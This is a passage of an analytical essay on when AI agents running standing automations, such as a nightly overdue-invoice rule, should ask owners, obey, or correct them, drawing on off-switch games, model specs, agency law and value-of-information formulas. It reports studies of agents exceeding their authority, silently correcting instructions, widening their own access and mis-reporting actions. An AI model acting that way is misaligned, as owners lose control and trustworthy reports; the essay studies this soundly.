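Yue's configuration and instruction were correct, but the agent dropped the instruction, so checking the configuration would not have revealed a problem. A run-time limit might still have helped, because it works whether the fault is in the configuration or in the agent. The limit would have to be stored outside the model's memory so that compaction couldn't remove it. It would also have to keep a running total across commands, since one of the commands in Yue's screenshot fetched only 20 messages at a time.

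### Estimating the agent's own doubt

Besides checking the automation, an agent can estimate how sure it is about what the owner wants. The simplest way is to ask the model for a confidence score, but a low score is hard to interpret. It may mean that the task is difficult, in which case the agent should proceed carefully, or that the request is unclear, in which case it should ask the owner.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates uncertainty about the request from uncertainty about the action. Before choosing each action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is. A score of 0 means the request specifies everything the agent needs, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent explains the score, picks an action, and separately rates its confidence in that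 action. If the request scores 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification, however confident it is in the action. The method only requires changing the prompt, so it works with commercial models whose internals developers can't access.

Matsnev tested the method with five models on simulated household chores and online shopping, after removing details from half of the tasks. For example, "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". The main measure was F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the agent's questions that were warranted) and recall *R* (the share of incomplete tasks it asked about): F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). On the household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68, 73% higher than with a single confidence score and 36% higher than with a single score that the agent could look back on in later steps.

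Those gains look smaller when compared with an agent that asks about every task. Because half of the tasks were incomplete, such an agent would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Matsnev's method was more accurate on household tasks, choosing correctly between asking and proceeding about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for that agent. On the shopping tasks, its average F1 was only 0.46 and its accuracy was just under 50%, no better than chance. Results also differed between models. GPT-5.1 was almost always right when it asked about a household task, but it asked about fewer than half of the incomplete ones.

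The extra self-assessment also reduced the share of tasks completed across all the tests, from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0%. Matsnev found that when the new method failed a task that the simplest one completed, the agent had often spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was complete. The models were overconfident with every method. Newer models have since replaced all five and may judge themselves better. But even a better model would be limited by the scale, which measures missing details. The invoice rule is missing none, so an agent could correctly give it a score of 0.

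Provenance analysis relies less on the agent's opinion of itself. It traces each action back to what the user said or to facts the agent has since looked up, and stops the action if it can't. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) introduces ProvenanceGuard, a separate program that does this just before an agent changes anything in the outside world. It doesn't check harmless steps, such as looking something up.

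ProvenanceGuard uses a language model to check three things in turn. The first is whether the tool matches the request. If the user asked to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money is the wrong one. The second is whether the details have a source. An amount of $300 has no source in that request, whereas $1,700 is acceptable if the user owes two months' rent at $850. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an e-mail, is exempt. The third is whether the user's words support only one action. If the user wrote "handle it" about a payment request, they could have meant paying or declining, so the program blocks the payment and the agent can ask. For this last check, the model isn't shown the action the agent proposed, so that it won't simply find reasons to approve it.

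She et al. compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt that asked a model whether an action was misaligned, meaning it departed from what the user intended. They used recorded runs from two existing tests and repeated the comparison with 11 models.

| Recorded runs | Measure | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 misaligned runs, mostly from incomplete requests | Missed | 44.3% | 2.1% |
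| 62 misaligned runs on office tasks | Missed | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| 34 runs with nothing wrong | Stopped | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 326 runs that did the office task correctly | Stopped | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The large drop to 2.1% comes from a set of runs chosen because the agent lacked information it needed. The improvement was smaller on office tasks, where agents went wrong in more varied ways. The increase in needless stops was not statistically significant, but with only 34 runs the test could easily have missed a real increase. Each case cost about a cent on average, and with two of the models tested a check took roughly three to eight seconds, which would hardly matter for an automation that runs overnight.

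She et al. point out that ProvenanceGuard takes the agent's own plan as its starting point, so a mistaken plan can justify mistaken actions. A standing automation's configuration poses the same problem. Every nightly notice is fully supported, because the rule calls for a final notice, the invoice list supplies the customer, and the invoice is more than 30 days overdue. ProvenanceGuard might flag the second night's notice if it saw the earlier one in the sent mail, but She et al. didn't test repeated runs.

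Provenance analysis may be more useful one step earlier, on the configuration itself. If an AI system built the invoice rule from the owner's sentence, an agent could trace each setting back to that sentence. It would find a source for the 30 days and the final notice, but none for "every night", the setting that causes the trouble, which the AI system must have added. In Yue's case, a program could have found that no deletion had the user's approval, but only if it kept its own copy of the original instruction, because the shortened conversation no longer contained it and the agent had lost it too.

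### When the odd configuration is what the owner wants

Chi and colleagues call all the interference they find a "threat", but they acknowledge that owners may want some of it. Someone on the tenth floor, for example, might be glad that the window opens before they get home. Chi and colleagues think that telling wanted interference from unwanted is "probably a non-computable problem", so HomeGuard describes what it has found and lets the owner decide. iRuler also lets the user judge how serious a warning is.

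Better software won't remove this limit, because the same configuration can be right for one shop and wrong for another. Suppose two shops have the same invoice rule, set to 30 days, but one gives its customers 30 days' grace and the other gives 60. Any check that reads only the configuration has to reach the same verdict on both rules, so it will be wrong about one of them. The agent might find the difference in the payment terms printed on the invoices or in old letters to customers. If the shop has never written its terms down, only the owner knows them.

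## What the agent should leave to the owner

An agent can check the invoice rule in every way available to it and still not know whether the owner wants a notice every night. A sensible division is for the agent to work out what the rule will do and tell the owner, who then chooses between the outcomes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for their models come close to this division, as does the law on people who act for others. It is harder to apply when the agent is fairly sure that the owner has made a mistake.

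### Reasons to run the automation as configured

Owners know things about their business that an agent can't look up. Suppose a baker's automation orders flour from the more expensive of two suppliers. An agent comparing price lists would see waste, but the baker may remember that this supplier gave the bakery credit in a bad year. But a rule can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the business. The shop owner who confused an event with a state knows the customers well and is wrong only about what the software will do each night. The agent therefore has good reason to leave the choice of supplier to the baker, but it should still question a trigger that keeps repeating.

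It also seems wrong for the agent to overrule the owner because the shop, not the agent, loses money if the invoice rule drives customers away. But people learn from consequences only when they see them, and the owner may see none until a customer complains about the fourteenth letter. The rule also affects the customers, since they get the letters.

People also have a right to make odd choices. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within their own life. Someone who wants yesterday's weather by e-mail every morning doesn't have to explain why. However, this right covers only what the owner chose. If an AI builder added "every night" to the invoice rule without the owner choosing it, an agent that runs the rule without comment is deferring to the builder's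 guess. A short question leaves the decision with the owner, who can answer "yes, I meant that".

The objection about predictability is harder to answer. An automation is useful because its owner doesn't have to watch it. If the agent might hold back a payment on any night when something looks odd, the owner has to check every morning whether the payment went out. A tool that follows the written rule is predictable only to someone who knows what the rule does, and Brackenbury and colleagues found that people are worse at predicting this for most kinds of buggy rule. That mainly supports asking questions before the first run, while the owner is still thinking about the rule. It gives less support to an agent that runs a rule 29 times and then holds back on the thirtieth when nothing has changed.

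### Reasons to question it

The shop owner set up the rule to get late customers to pay, and the configuration is evidence of how they hoped to do that. The agent may have other evidence, such as a note attached to the rule or the result of a dry run, which it would miss if it looked only at the configuration.

Apart from the owner's settings, an agent often has poor evidence about whether a rule is a problem. Cobb and colleagues studied installed rules and found that roughly four in five of those flagged by software carried no realistic risk. A setting the owner chose should count for more than an agent's general sense that something looks unusual. This is a good reason to question fewer rules, but it doesn't justify silence when a dry run shows that each of 40 customers would get five final notices in a week.

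Harm to other people is a separate reason to question an automation. The late customers didn't set up the rules, and neither did the relatives and neighbours whom some of the rules in Cobb and colleagues' study monitored. The owner can accept a risk to the shop but can't accept a risk to other people on their behalf. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider the wellbeing of people it isn't working for.

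But concern for the customers doesn't give the agent authority to act for them. A stern letter to someone who owes money is legitimate even though it's unwelcome, and an agent that softened it out of sympathy would be working for the customer instead of the owner. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's counterpart to the constitution, forbids its models to enforce laws or morality on their own initiative. Harm to others is therefore a reason for the agent to speak up sooner and, if the harm is serious, to refuse to carry out the step, but it doesn't entitle the agent to take over the shop's debt collection.

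Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, argue that a person deciding whether to delegate to an AI system should weigh how well its values match their own, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions it can take. An agent may well predict the invoice rule's effects better than the owner does but know less about which effects the owner minds. A wrong guess about what the owner minds matters more if the agent can send letters than if it can only draft them.

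### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of part of this disagreement. The paper is about whether a robot would let a person switch it off, but the model fits any agent that can either act or let somebody else decide first. The agent's goal is to benefit the person, but it is uncertain whether a particular action would do so. It can take the action, drop it, or announce it and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

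Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the agent estimates that an action is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.7 and −50 with probability 0.3. If the action is sending a second round of notices, the +10 might represent faster payment and the −50 lost customers. Dropping the action is worth 0. Taking it blindly is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8.

An owner who never errs would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking such an owner is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

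Real owners make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.3 × *e* × (−50) = 7 − 22*e*.

| Owner's error rate | Act without asking | Drop the action | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −8 | 0 | 7 |
| 20% | −8 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 40% | −8 | 0 | −1.8 |

Asking stops being worthwhile when the error rate reaches 7/22, or about 32%. Above that rate, it is better for the agent to drop the action without asking.

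If the agent is more optimistic, an unreliable owner can make asking worse than acting. With a 0.9 chance of +10 and a 0.1 chance of −50, acting without asking has an expected value of 4. Asking an owner who errs 40% of the time has an expected value of 3.4, so the agent should go ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

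The lay owners who most need help can still be worth asking, because their error rate depends on the question. The shop owner might well give the wrong answer if the agent asked whether the trigger should be an event or a state, but would probably give the right one if it asked whether each customer should get the same letter five times. An agent that expects a poor answer should try to find a better question before deciding not to ask.

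Owners may also make fewer errors when more is at stake. The table assumes the same error rate whatever the stakes, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people mostly go wrong when little depends on the answer. In their formula, the person allows an action worth *U* with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With β = 20 and the original odds, the owner would wrongly stop the good action 38% of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 8% of the time. Asking would then be worth 3.2.

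Leaving a decision to the owner only helps if the owner can see what is at stake. An owner who thinks an invoice rule sends a single letter will approve it just as readily when it would write to a thousand customers as when it would write to ten. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original off-switch paper's assumptions about the agent's beliefs and the human's errors are usually unrealistic. It solves the game for any such beliefs and errors, and shows that the agent's best choice depends on only five statistics.

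The agent's own uncertainty matters as much as the owner's reliability. If the agent is certain that an action is good, asking the owner gains nothing and can do harm if the owner makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Matsnev found language models overconfident in tests of when to ask, so an agent that relied on its own estimates would probably ask too rarely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game also ignores the time and attention that each question takes from the owner.

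### When an agent can do better than obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that can't ask the person questions. In each round, the person orders an action, and the agent either obeys or does something else. The person's preferences are weights on the features of each action, which for the baker's flour might be price, delivery time and quality. The agent doesn't know the weights, but it can estimate them from the orders so far. The person usually orders the best action, and is more likely to make a mistake when two actions are close in value.

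Milli and colleagues compared this agent with one that always obeys. They prove that if the agent's model of the person is right, choosing the best action in light of all past orders does at least as well on average as obeying, and does better unless the person never errs. The agent does better because earlier orders contain information about the present one. If the baker has chosen the faster supplier nineteen times and then chooses the slower one at the same price and quality, the twentieth order is probably a slip. The agent's long-run advantage is larger when the person errs often, but it takes longer to learn what that person wants because the orders are less reliable evidence.

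In simulations, agents whose models left out something their owners cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and in some cases the owners would have been better off with blind obedience. If the agent's model covers price, delivery time and quality but not gratitude, it can't represent the baker's real reason for using the more expensive supplier. The agent will put the orders down to error or infer a wrong reason, such as a taste for high prices. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the agent more obedient than necessary, but it still learned to do better than blind obedience.

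A simple way for the agent to estimate the weights is to pick the ones that make the past orders most likely. Milli and colleagues show that an agent using this method will obey the first order as long as some plausible set of preferences would make that order the best choice. They also show that it acts the same way even if it misjudges how error-prone the person is. The theoretically optimal method has neither property, so the simpler one may be safer for an agent that doesn't know how competent its owner is.

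Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect missing features. The agent obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, checks in the background whether it would have chosen the same action knowing only that order. An agent with a good model nearly always would. If the agent would often have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped agents with missing features and barely reduced the others' performance in the long run.

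Automations give an agent much less to learn from. The owner configures the rule once, so a hundred runs still count as one order. If the owner hasn't changed the rule since then, that is weak evidence that it is right, because the owner may not be watching. Owners' mistakes also differ from those of Milli and colleagues' simulated people, whose random errors tend to cancel out over many orders. An owner who thinks that a state trigger fires only once will make the same mistake in every rule, and an agent learning from those rules would conclude that the owner likes repetition.

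Both differences strengthen the paper's practical advice that agents should, for now, err on the side of obedience. The paper's agent can only obey or disobey. An agent that can also tell the owner about its doubt has less reason to disobey.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. The revision also adds guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026), so the October 2025 version is still a reasonable guide to the details.

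In that version, a model facing an unclear request should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask where appropriate. If it is acting as an agent, it should be more cautious and try to limit irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. OpenAI also says the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences when the user has made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not", or when an instruction doesn't fit what the user otherwise seems to want. Once the agent has noticed that a final notice is going out every night, the invoice rule is an instruction that doesn't fit what the owner seems to want.

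One passage says that a model should typically ignore instructions that don't apply, and it includes those "suspected to be mistaken." The passage refers to the section that calls for confirmation, so the more natural reading is that the agent should stop treating a suspect instruction as settled and ask the owner about it. An agent that read the passage alone could take it as permission to drop the invoice rule.

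OpenAI also says that an agent should agree on a scope with the user and must not go outside it, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. The scope covers the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user will accept, and the points at which the agent must pause. If a wider scope would give a much better result, the agent should say so and ask for approval. OpenAI also warns against making the scope too narrow, because people who have to confirm every trivial step may start to confirm everything automatically.

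Every scope must also have a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. For a standing automation, that limit would work as an expiry date. The owner of a shop that had started to offer payment by instalments would have to review the invoice rule on that date, and might notice that it no longer suited the shop.

OpenAI's example for side effects is a user who asks for old promotional e-mails to be deleted. The model offers to archive them instead, so that the user can recover them, and to list newsletters before unsubscribing from any. It then waits for an answer. An agent that archived the e-mails but reported them as deleted would be cautious but would mislead the user.

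OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company prefers ranking instructions by who gave them to letting models judge which instructions deserve to be followed. If models judged this by OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them. The paper also describes the Spec as partly a target that OpenAI's models don't yet fully meet.

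Anthropic relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to look for the goal behind them. Their main examples come from programming. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one a user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can raise concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and should avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

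The constitution says Claude should give the benefit of the doubt to unusual instructions from businesses that build on Claude. For example, an airline might tell its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. A new employee given the same instruction would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to predict delays, and would comply. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it.

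This reasoning applies only partly to lay owners. The airline presumably knew what its instruction would do. When a lay owner's rule looks odd, the owner may have a private reason for it or may have misunderstood the software, and the agent often can't tell which. A good reason for paying more for flour is easy to imagine, but a good reason for sending the same customer a "final" notice every night is much harder to think of, so that instruction deserves less trust even though it only annoys people.

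For the invoice rule, OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance leads to nearly the same behaviour. The agent tells the owner about the repeated notices, is careful about sending more before the owner answers, and accepts the owner's decision. The guidance differs more when an agent is confident and the owner is away. OpenAI's rule about scope forbids any correction the owner hasn't authorised. Anthropic's guidance also discourages such a correction but leaves more to the model's judgement.

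### What a human agent would owe the owner

Courts had to decide how literally people should take instructions from others long before software could act on them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises US law on this. The duties it describes bind people, not software, but they are a useful comparison because they come from disputes over real instructions.

Under section 2.02, an agent's authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands what the principal (the person the agent acts for) has said and wants to achieve. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would. Section 8.11 also requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on relevant facts, including those it has reason to know the principal would want and those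 that matter to its work. The principal can decline certain information, and the duty doesn't apply if passing on a fact would breach a superior duty to someone else.

Suppose the shop owner gives the invoice rule to a bookkeeper instead of an agent. The bookkeeper checks the invoices every evening but sends only one final notice for each, because a final notice is meant to be sent once. This is a sensible reading of the instruction, not disobedience, because the instruction doesn't specify what to do about an invoice that has already had its notice. If the owner had written "and again every night until they pay", the bookkeeper could no longer read the instruction as a request for one notice. They would have to raise the matter with the owner, then either follow the owner's lawful decision or refuse the job.

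An AI agent has some room to interpret an instruction written in ordinary language, and it should choose the sensible reading when the wording leaves something open. Departing from what the owner has already decided is a correction, which requires the owner's permission. It can be hard to tell interpretation from correction, especially when a configuration combines a sentence the owner wrote with settings that an AI builder added.

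Exactly where that line falls matters less because the agent has a duty to pass on facts. A good bookkeeper would mention that each customer got one notice and that there would be no repeats. An owner who did want nightly letters would find out the next day and could say so. Likewise, an agent that reports how it interpreted its instructions doesn't have to interpret every one correctly.

### Why silent correction is a fault of its own

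A silent correction can overstep the agent's authority even when it produces exactly the result the owner wanted. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging agents only by results. It describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which e-mails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list but has already archived and deleted some of them. All were unimportant, so she has lost nothing of value, but the agent made decisions when she had asked only for suggestions.

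To measure how often this happens, researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and turned them into 286 test tasks. For each task, they wrote down what the user asked for, what would count as finishing it, and which actions would go beyond the user's authority. The test environment didn't block those actions, but the agent could always finish the task without them. The agent could also contact a simulated user, who answered questions but never volunteered where the limits were.

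Four models attempted the tasks at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and harness. Agents that finished a task did not necessarily stay within their authority. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks and had the highest rates of runs in which the agent both finished the task and exceeded its authority.

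| Comparison | Runs in which the agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
| Overstepping would cause direct harm / would not | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task / ordinary pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Low / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

Agents overstepped about as often when it did no direct harm as when it did (the difference in the first row is not statistically significant). A test that counted only harm would miss the harmless cases, such as a silent correction that works. The second row suggests that protection against attackers won't solve the problem, and *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) supports this. It tested 13 models without any attacker and found that agents widened their own authority because extra access looked useful, most often by collecting more data than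 they needed early in a task.

The rate in everyday use is probably not 19.2%. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which agents had already gone wrong, so the tasks tempt agents to overstep more than ordinary work does. But they counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed other oversteps. The tasks were also short, one-off jobs rather than standing automations that the user had configured.

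Silently correcting an automation has drawbacks that Zhang and colleagues' short tasks couldn't show. Suppose the agent leaves the invoice rule as written but sends each customer only one notice. The correction exists only in the agent's behaviour. If the provider replaces the model, or the agent loses its record of what it sent, the nightly letters may start again, and the owner won't know why a rule that worked for months has failed. And if a customer disputes what the shop sent, the owner has to answer for a decision they didn't know the agent had made.

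An agent that edits the configuration itself at least leaves a trace, but the owner may never look at it. A product may also let the agent edit rules, but that doesn't establish that it should. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) distinguishes what a platform allows an agent to do from what somebody has assigned it to do. It studies groups of agents that share computer systems, where permissions are broad and change slowly while assignments can change hourly. Similarly, an owner who clicks "allow" so that an agent can set up an automation also gives it the ability to rewrite the rule later, probably without meaning to ask for that.

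The last row of the table suggests that asking the user helps but doesn't prove it, because agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to recognise. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, Zhang and colleagues still found that the odds of overstepping were 40% lower in runs where the agent had consulted the user.

Owners who want fewer questions can give the agent more authority in advance. The shop owner might write, "If a rule would send anyone the same letter twice, send it once and tell me on Friday." The agent could then stop the repeats on the second night without waiting for an answer.

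## Working out whether a question is worth its cost

Authority given in advance covers only the cases the owner foresaw. In other cases, the agent has to decide whether a doubt is worth asking the owner about. A standard way to decide is to compare each option's expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this method to software that can act, ask or do nothing.

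### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read each e-mail as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was in between, LookOut asked whether the user wanted to schedule something.

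The boundaries depend on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user. Here are some invented values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

If the probability that the user wants an appointment is *p*, acting is worth *p*, asking is worth 0.8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*), and doing nothing is worth 0.3*p* + (1 − *p*). Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.375, and acting is better than asking when *p* is above about 0.78.

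These thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window bothers people more when they are absorbed in other work, so the program should require stronger evidence before opening one. Someone in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, so it should act on weaker evidence. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. It could also do less when it was uncertain, such as showing the whole week instead of guessing a time when a message mentioned no clear day.

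LookOut acted only when it had a reason to, but a standing automation runs unless the agent has a reason to stop it, because the owner has already asked for it. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that something is wrong with the configuration.

### A rule for standing automations

Suppose the agent has a doubt before running an automation and can either run it or ask first. Comparing the two options requires seven quantities. The right-hand column gives illustrative values for the overdue-invoice rule.

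| Term | Meaning | Invoice rule |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the configuration is wrong | 0.3 |
| *r* | Chance that asking gets a fault fixed | 0.8 |
| *L* | Loss from a fault until someone notices it | $2,400 |
| *c* | Cost of interrupting the owner | $2 |
| *d* | Cost of delaying the run | $10 |
| *f* | Chance that the question leads the owner to spoil a correct configuration | 0.05 |
| *G* | Loss if that happens | $100 |

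Running without asking has an expected loss of *pL*. Asking costs *c* + *d* whatever the answer is. Some faults will survive the question, which adds *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The question can also do damage of its own. An owner who hears "are you sure about the 30 days?" may lose confidence in a correct setting and change it, which adds (1 − *p*)*fG*. The agent should ask first if running would cost more than all of this together:

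*pL* > *c* + *d* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fG*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *r*)*L* from both sides leaves the rule:

**Ask first if *p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*.**

The off-switch game compares much the same options but charges nothing for the question.

In the dry run, the invoice rule sent 160 surplus notices between Monday and Friday. If each one costs the shop $15 in goodwill and time spent on complaints, *L* is $2,400. The left side of the decision rule is then 0.3 × 0.8 × $2,400 = $576, and the right side is $2 + $10 + 0.7 × 0.05 × $100 = $15.50, so asking is clearly worth it. The two sides are equal when 1,920*p* = 17 − 5*p*, so asking would still be worth it at any *p* above about 0.9%.

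Monday's notices are due either way, so the agent can send them and ask the owner at the same time. This avoids the $10 delay as long as the owner answers before Tuesday's run.

Suppose a rule may be mislabeling newsletters, a fault that would waste about $5 of the owner's time before someone noticed. With the same *p* and *r*, asking would save 0.3 × 0.8 × $5 = $1.20 on average, which is less than the $2 cost of the interruption alone. The agent should run the rule and mention the doubt in its next report. If the owner reads the report anyway, an extra line might cost 20 cents of attention. Even if that line got a fault fixed only half the time, it would save 75 cents on average.

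For the newsletters, the agent would have to be more than 50% sure of a fault before a question was worth asking, even if the delay did no harm and the question carried no risk. For the invoices, 0.9% is enough. No single threshold suits both rules, which is a weakness of methods like Matsnev's, where the agent asks whenever its score for missing details reaches 0.5. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of fixed confidence thresholds. The paper's agent weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands from the user. In tests on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. Its lead was largest when questions demanded a lot of effort, reaching up to 1.36 points on the paper's utility scale.

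### What repetition changes

The owner has to answer a question only once, but a faulty automation causes a loss every time it runs. The next table extends the invoice example to different delays before anyone notices the fault, still with 40 late customers, none of whom pays in the meantime.

| Nights before someone notices | Surplus notices | *L* | Asking pays once *p* passes |
|---|---|---|---|
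| 1 | 0 | $0 | Never |
| 2 | 40 | $600 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 160 | $2,400 | 0.9% |
| 14 | 520 | $7,800 | 0.3% |

In a real shop some customers would pay along the way, so the loss would grow more slowly.

An agent that judges each run separately can make mistakes even with trivial rules. Suppose the newsletter rule wastes $5 of the owner's time every month. The question isn't worth asking for any single month, and the agent could reach that conclusion twelve times. But if nobody would notice the fault for a year, *L* is $60 and asking saves $14.40 on average, which is more than the $2 cost of interrupting the owner. The agent therefore has to estimate both what a fault costs per run and how long it would go unnoticed. A line in a report also helps, because it may shorten that time.

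### Irreversible actions and harm to other people

*L* also depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. If a rule moves 160 files to the wrong folder, the agent can move them back in seconds once the owner objects, and the loss is a few minutes of confusion, but it can't take back 160 letters once they are sent. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible step in a workflow limits which corrections remain possible, so the loss includes everything that follows from that step. For example, if a final notice triggers a debt-collection process, the agent should include the harm from that process in *L*, along with the harm from the unwelcome letter.

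Irreversibility also affects how long an agent can watch before it asks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, meaning a choice of when to stop gathering evidence and act. An agent that waits may find out whether it needs help, but an irreversible action may happen first. The invoice agent can safely wait through Monday's run, but an agent about to delete old customer records would learn nothing useful by deleting them.

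When a possible loss is very large, asking is worthwhile under the formula even at probabilities too small for an agent to estimate. If a faulty deletion would cost $50,000 and the other values stay the same, asking is worthwhile once *p* passes about 0.04%. No agent can reliably tell a 0.04% chance of a fault from a 0.4% chance. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on voice-controlled agents, describes the same problem in terms of the confidence an agent needs before acting, which approaches certainty as the harm from a wrong action grows. In its example, the agent is 95% sure that someone was addressing it, 95% sure who was speaking, and 95% sure what they said. Its combined confidence is only about 86%, which justifies acting only if the harm from a mistake would be no more than about 1.1 times the value of success. For permanent deletions and large payments, it makes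 more sense to require confirmation before the first run than to calculate each time.

Delay can cause irreversible harm too. Holding back an insurance payment might let the policy lapse, so *d* can be larger than *L*, especially when the owner is away.

*L* should also include harm to other people. The $15 per notice covers only the shop's loss. If each needless letter also causes the customer $5 worth of worry, *L* rises from $2,400 to $3,200. How soon anyone notices the problem also depends on who is harmed. Customers who get five final notices will probably complain, but neighbours recorded by a camera rule may never find out, so the harm can continue for as long as the rule does. *r* may also be lower when the loss falls on someone else, because the owner has less reason to change the rule.

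### How agents estimate the value of a question

The left side of the rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, because the decider learned something first. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. A question has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer is.

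*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a test that presents each decision as an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best choice. A shop owner's wishes aren't written as an optimisation problem, so an agent has to estimate how much a missing fact matters.

One method is to imagine what the owner might want and how they might answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent called REVOIR that does this with a language model at each turn. In one of their tests it works as follows:

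1. It writes down five guesses about what the user wants and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores become probabilities.
2. It drafts five possible questions.
3. For each question, it simulates the answer that a user with each of the five intentions would give, updates its guesses, and estimates how well it could then do the task.
4. It subtracts the cost of the question and the answer, and compares the best question with acting immediately. It asks only if asking comes out ahead.

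The cost of a question depends on limits the user sets on how many words they are willing to read and write. A message within the limit has no cost. Above the limit, the cost rises steadily until the message is twice as long as the limit.

For the invoice rule, two guesses would be enough: "one notice per invoice" and "a notice every night until they pay". The question "Should each customer get this once or every night?" is valuable because the answer changes what the agent does. The answer to "Should I use the shop's logo?" may be just as uncertain, but it hardly matters.

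Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given other users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users included in those examples and 56.0% for new users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1, so REVOIR probably stopped asking because it predicted no further benefit, rather than to avoid the penalty.

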